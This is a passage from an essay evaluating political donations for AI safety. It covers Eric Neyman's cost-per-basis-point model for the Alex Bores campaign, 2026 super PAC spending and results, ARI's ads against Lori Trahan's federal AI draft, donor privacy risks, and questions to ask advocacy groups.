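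California's success therefore gave New York's governor a model for a law, but also a weaker text with which to replace a stronger bill. If amendments halve the law's value from 2 basis points to 1, the hypothetical campaign that raised its chances by 5 percentage points costs $40 million per basis point instead of $20 million. An estimate of a campaign's cost-effectiveness should therefore use the law the governor will probably sign, which may be much weaker than the bill in the fundraising appeal.

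### The Bores campaign

On 20 October 2025 Bores announced that he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, which covers much of Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered. The same day Eric Neyman, who was putting together a working group to rank political donations, urged donors to support Bores and published a rare attempt to quantify every step between a donation and a reduction in risk.

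Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, in which case 1,000 extra votes would change the result. He guessed that a campaign typically spends $100 to win one more vote, and tripled this for an expensive New York race. An extra 1,000 votes would then cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which works out to roughly $190,000 per point. Money given on the first day would do more, because a strong start attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. Neyman multiplied its value by 2.5, which lowered the cost to about $75,000 per point. He then allowed 10% for the extra opposition spending it might provoke and arrived at $85,000.

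The second half of the estimate concerns what a win would be worth. Neyman thought the chance of an existential catastrophe would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government made wise or unwise decisions about AI. He attributed 10% of the government's influence to Congress, and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later have influence elsewhere, for example in the cabinet:

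5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

That is 2 basis points. At $85,000 per percentage point, 100 points would cost $8.5 million, so each basis point costs about $4.25 million. The $8.5 million figure only scales up the value of a small gift, and nobody could have bought certain victory for that amount.

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) rebuilt the election half of the model and replaced most of its single guesses with ranges. He thought the structure was reasonable, but the middle 50% of his estimates ran from $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point increase in the chance of winning. If a win is worth 2 basis points, that is $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point. Most of the spread comes from the cost of winning a vote. In fifteen minutes of searching, he found one paper that put it at $145 in elections from 1990 to 2000 and a campaign mail experiment that implied an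 unbelievably low figure. He called two other inputs, the bonus for early money and the discount for opposition spending, completely made up. He did not check how a seat in Congress would reduce risk, which he considered much harder to estimate.

By April 2026, raising Bores's chance of winning cost about four times as much as it had earlier. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman calculated that $3,500 would raise that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or nearly $350,000 per point. Donations no longer had the added value of arriving early, and because both sides were spending heavily, the same gift would win about five votes instead of twelve. Neyman now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, up from 20%. He also thought a win would be worth more than before, because it would show other politicians that they could survive attacks from the AI industry.

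Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, by about 39% to 35%. Super PACs favouring AI safety rules spent $19 million to support Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* gives about $18 million, including spending by a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The Public First network alone spent roughly $13 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher.

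The defeat is weak evidence against the model, because Neyman expected Bores to lose. A donor who had thought Bores's true chance of winning was equally likely to be 30% or 10% should still put about 44% on the higher figure after the loss. The margin of about 4,300 votes doesn't contradict the model either, under which a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes had only a 1.6% chance.

The race gave better evidence about the estimate's inputs. Neyman had assumed that the industry's super PAC would spend about $2 million if it made a serious effort, and it spent four times that. Bores's side also had a lot of money, which makes it less likely that more would have won him the race. Jeff Kaufman, who gave to Bores, recalls in *coming around to political donations* that Carrick Flynn, an earlier candidate popular with effective altruists, also lost, and "not for lack of funding". Two defeats don't settle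 how much campaign money matters, but they are a reason to be cautious about estimates of what an extra vote costs in a race that has already attracted millions.

No election result could test the claim that Bores would make Congress 2% better. The 2% has to measure how much better he would be than whoever would have won without him. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), and after his victory he promised to pursue much the same AI rules. If Lasher does half as much good on AI as Neyman expected of Bores, the October price doubles to $8.5 million per basis point. Neyman's best reply is that Bores would have made AI safety his first priority and already understood it well, while most politicians who vote the right way do neither.

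### Claims of 25 times, 10 times and 5 times

In December 2025 Neyman wrote that giving to Bores that month was about 25 times better than giving to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, he lowered the estimate to around 10 times. The estimates differ because he thinks that much of the future's value depends on how well people govern it if no takeover happens, and that Bores would help with that too.

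Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, said in Eevee's thread that some gifts to politicians and PACs looked 5 times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. Kim passed this on without verifying it, and suggested that Meta's plan to spend $65 million on super PACs was a good sign that such giving works. The plan shows that Meta expects the spending to work, which is much weaker evidence than an actual result.

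Neyman's and Stein-Perlman's estimates cannot be combined to compare the best 501(c)(4) groups with charities, because they compare different things. Dividing 25 by 5 would make the groups 5 times as good as charities, and using 10 instead of 25 would make them twice as good, which would still make up for the lost deduction. Neyman's figure is for one candidate in one month, and he expected gifts to be worth little more than half as much from January. Stein-Perlman was writing about politicians and PACs in general on 1 October, before Bores had entered the race. He also compared them with the best 501(c)(4) groups, while Neyman used ordinary charities, so the result would not help a donor choosing between the best group of each kind.

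The result of this division is sensitive to a small correction. In October, Neyman considered Bores the best political opportunity by a factor of 2 or 3. If the gifts Stein-Perlman had in mind were 2.5 times less effective than giving to Bores, Neyman's figures of 25 and 10 become 10 and 4 for those gifts. Dividing by 5 then makes 501(c)(4) groups either 2 or 0.8 times as good as charities. The two estimates also don't provide independent support for political giving, since Stein-Perlman had commented on Neyman's October analysis before its publication.

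Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of how 501(c)(4) groups compare with research charities. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), a forum user asked for publicly available figures on any AI safety organisations, like those GiveWell produces for global health charities. Dickens replied that no such evaluator existed. He said anyone could make a rough estimate, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and different inputs would give very different answers. He still thought people should make such estimates more often.

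Others in the thread described practical obstacles. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates go out of date quickly. For example, a group that works with one political party can lose much of its value after an election. Austin, of the funding platform Manifund, added that few people want to publish criticism of colleagues in such a small field, and that large funders gain little by sharing their analyses. Manifund later published an analysis of AI safety YouTubers, but by April 2026 it had no others planned.

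Neel Nanda suggested the more realistic aim of estimating what another million dollars would do under stated assumptions, so that donors can use the figures closest to their own views. An advocacy group could do this for a single bill by saying how likely the bill is to pass now, what an extra lobbyist would change, and which provisions the group expects to survive. A research charity could name the developers it expects to use its method and explain why they would.

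## How political giving can go wrong

An estimate that counts only a campaign's chance of success overstates its value if the campaign could also do harm. The invented campaign spends $2 million to add 5 percentage points to the chance of passing a law worth 2 basis points. If it also has a 2% chance of causing another law of the same value to fail, the expected benefit falls from 0.1 to 0.06 basis points, and the cost per basis point rises from $20 million to about $33 million. Nobody can measure that 2%, but donors can look for signs that one group is more likely than another to do damage.

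### Backfire and partisanship

Funders wary of advocacy fear that it will tie AI safety to one party, lock in a poor law or use up lawmakers' attention. Even Williams agreed that these risks justified some caution.

Competition for congressional staffers' attention was a stronger worry in 2025 than it is now. Green-Lowe had estimated that the average staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so one clumsy group could use up time that a better one needed. Williams replied that groups with the same goal seldom compete for time, because a good meeting makes an office more interested in the subject. As an example, Williams cited Representative Bill Foster, who came to a Center for AI Policy demonstration day and later attended other AI safety events. One case is weak evidence, but AI has since become a campaign issue, and half an hour a year is surely too low for most offices today.

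Bad laws are a more lasting problem. Williams noted that Congress has historically repealed fewer than one law in full per two-year term, and suggested writing an expiry date into any AI law that people fear will age badly. Dickens is less worried, because lawmakers can strengthen a weak law without repealing it, as they did with the first environmental protections. He looked briefly at historical cases and found that weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not. His argument doesn't apply to a federal law that bars states from going further, since states have passed the main American AI safety laws so far.

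Dickens also argues from research on protests. His review, *Do protests work?*, relied on natural experiments, most of which compared places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps marchers at home for reasons unrelated to their cause. He left out laboratory experiments. He also left out simple correlations, since people may protest because a cause is already popular. Peaceful protests increased public support and votes for the cause, but there was some evidence that violent ones backfired. Dickens, who disclosed a gift to the protest group PauseAI US, reasons that if even protests don't backfire, tamer kinds of advocacy probably don't either. He admits that he has no direct evidence for this step, and that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default.

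Research on protests is a reason not to assume that public campaigning backfires, but it provides very little evidence about lobbying. The studies measured opinion and votes, while a lobbyist tries to influence policymakers. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* reports shifts of about 2% to 5% in opinion and voting, but more mixed effects on policy, which depend heavily on the political setting. A campaign can also raise average support while driving the two parties apart, and a study of average support would count that as a success.

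Williams responded to the concern about partisanship by arguing that AI was entering politics anyway, so the question was whether careful advocates would make the split better or worse. The split is now visible on at least one issue, data centres. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (a booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres while Democrats averaged 1.97, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The ratings as a whole were much more mixed. AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats.

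Some safety groups are trying to keep both parties involved. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A donor can check whether a group has senior staff from both parties and whether lawmakers from both have recently worked with it on a bill.

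### Counter-spending and the 2026 midterms

Leicht thinks safety money tends to be self-defeating when it is concentrated in a few recognisable groups, because opponents can easily raise money against them and cancel out a campaign for a fraction of its cost. Neither side wants the other to claim a victory, so both spend in the same districts. Leicht wrote in the summer that candidates were avoiding the subject of AI as a result, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position on it. This is another reason Leicht wants new groups with a wider range of politics.

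The 2026 campaign only partly fits this account. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) recounts that the industry moved first. Leading the Future started in August 2025, and Public First, the safety side's biggest election fund, followed months later to counter it. But the two networks then put $50.7 million into the primaries, and $21.3 million of that, or 42%, went into the fight over Alex Bores, the kind of expensive contest Leicht warned about.

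After the primaries, the industry network mostly avoided close races. Observers told Sledge this was because the AI super PACs had realised how unpopular the technology had become, which is a different reason from fear of a rival's money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that by 6 November the industry's super PACs had spent $27.9 million over the cycle, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry had spent $44.4 million.

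Gage also names the general-election candidates whose races tested each network. Leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, they divide like this:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (industry) | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First (safety) | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and party explains these results much better than the networks' spending does.

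The populist groups' record is the most impressive but has the same weakness. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance lost none of the 11 contests in which they opposed a candidate. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him, and nine of the ten people they opposed were Republicans. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters said the same of other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

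Donors should be suspicious of win rates. The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, the model for the AI networks, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leicht's claim that safety money frightens candidates away from AI looks weaker after November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, reports that some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less because Leading the Future lost in South Carolina. The group spent $4.8 million there, more than on any other general-election race, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in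 South Carolina*. Public anger about data centres probably did more than safety money to embolden candidates, but the safety money doesn't seem to have scared them off.

Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and has promised to return in 2028, so counter-spending remains a risk for anyone funding a prominent race. A 501(c)(4) group that only lobbies gives opponents less to attack. Donors to groups that do election work can ask which races the groups plan to enter and whether a well-funded opponent has already committed money to those races.

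### The advertisements against Lori Trahan

A gift may also pay for a campaign the donor would have opposed. In June 2026, ARI ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was writing a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes her as one of her party's leading negotiators on AI.

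Their draft paired federal safety rules with limits on state laws. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). They would also have to hire government-licensed assessors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. State attorneys general could help enforce the rules. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but they would keep their laws on how companies deploy AI and their general laws on civil rights, privacy and product liability.

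ARI started its campaign the week the draft came out, after Trahan had announced she was working on it. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes two ads with a six-figure budget. One used footage of 1960s civil rights marches and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots, a suicide and a school shooting, then asked viewers to call her office. Leicht objected that the campaign ignored the draft's safety provisions, which would have been a real gain.

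ARI had serious reasons to oppose the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, who also speaks for Public First, said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the bill would turn the existing minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum while the technology was changing fast. He also said Congress could pass safeguards without removing state protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). More than forty civil society groups wrote to Trahan opposing the draft, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the provision (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the limits on states.

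Trahan replied that she was taking the toughest state laws and making them national. Carson conceded, in a newspaper article that MASSterList quotes, that the draft left many state rules on deployed AI in place, but he thought this wasn't enough to protect the public. MASSterList's columnist thought the ads would do little except alienate an ally and warn others not to work with Republicans.

Later events have supported ARI's position more than its ads. Leicht thought ARI was betting that waiting would bring a better deal. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan's support. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill back to the draft. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, now proposes to strengthen it by placing independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies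 and letting the government pause models that pose a catastrophic risk. Hashim expects Congress to pass an even stronger law, with narrower limits on the states.

But most of the improvement came from the Democrats' victory in November, which ARI's ads did nothing to bring about, and no bill has passed yet. The ads did not drive Trahan away from the subject, but they may have made other lawmakers more careful about compromise. Nobody can tell whether such lawmakers have decided against writing bills as a result.

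A donor who cares about child safety and civil rights as well as extinction could be happy with what ARI did, but one who would have given up some state powers in return for federal audits paid for an attack on that trade. Restricting the gift to another project wouldn't solve this, because it would free the group's other money for the ads. Before giving, it helps to check who else is in a group's coalition, since a group that depends on child-safety organisations and labour unions will find it hard to accept a deal that covers only catastrophic risk.

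### Public gifts and private ones

Part of the case for individual political giving is that ordinary people, unlike foundations, have no reputation to protect. This is close to true for someone who gives a small sum to a 501(c)(4) group, which does not have to name its donors publicly. It is less true for campaign donors, because federal records name anyone who gives a campaign more than $200 in total and show where they work.

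Contributors to LessWrong warn that public records of political donations may count against a donor who later seeks a government job. The risk is greatest for someone who hopes to work on AI policy under either party and has given only to one. Giving to a 501(c)(4) group is more private but helps a particular candidate much less. A donor who may want a policy career can avoid most of the risk by funding lobbying instead of elections.

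Political giving is riskier for staff of AI companies. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* used the federal records to trace 302 donations, worth more than $880,000, that Anthropic employees had made by the end of March 2026. Bores had received $186,000 of this money and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, more than $110,000. The article named Jan Leike, then a senior safety researcher at the company, and reported that he had given more than $24,000. Anthropic said its employees give as private citizens, but journalists and rival candidates can add the gifts together and present them as the company's money.

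Political donations can also hurt the candidate. Bores's opponents used the support he received from Public First to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. Wiener won his seat in Congress despite similar backing, so the accusation doesn't always lead to defeat. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that direct gifts may draw less hostility than super PAC advertising, which the candidate cannot control. Individual donors therefore face a reputational barrier, but for most of them it is lower than a foundation's.

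Private gifts draw criticism for secrecy instead. Transformer called Public First Action a "dark money" group because it passed anonymous donations to super PACs while naming accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future's main super PAC disclosed its donors, although it also funded a nonprofit that did not. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave Public First's super PACs $500,000 under his own name, considered the use of a nonprofit "pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but people will probably call it hypocritical in a movement that asks AI companies to be open. Donors who don't need anonymity can reduce that criticism by letting the group publish their names.

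### What can go wrong with research

A failed research project usually wastes money and the researchers' time but doesn't make the world much worse. Williams acknowledged that this is the main reason cautious funders prefer research. It's an advantage, but this kind of waste can be very common. A charity can publish a respected paper every few months without changing how anyone trains or releases a model.

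Safety research can also speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Safety-minded researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and AI companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots. The technique may also have made those models less harmful, so its net effect on risk is disputed. Donors can ask a research charity which developers have used its methods, what else those methods make possible, and whether the charity has ever withheld a result.

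Advocates have this problem too. Dickens believes that much early advocacy backfired because people heard that AI would be enormously important and decided to build it. He wants advocates to stress AI's danger rather than its importance.

### Questions to ask a 501(c)(4) group

A group may have good reasons not to discuss its strategy in writing, but it should be able to answer most of these in a conversation:

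- What would you do with my gift that you couldn't do without it?
- Would you support a federal bill with strong safety rules if it also limited state laws? Which terms would make you refuse?
- Which bills and lawmakers have you campaigned against in the past year, and can I see the advertisements?
- Which Republicans and which Democrats have worked with you recently?
- How much of your budget goes to elections, including grants to super PACs, and how did you do in the competitive races?
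- Who are your largest donors, and will you keep my name private or publish it if I ask?
- What result over the next year would convince you that your approach was failing?
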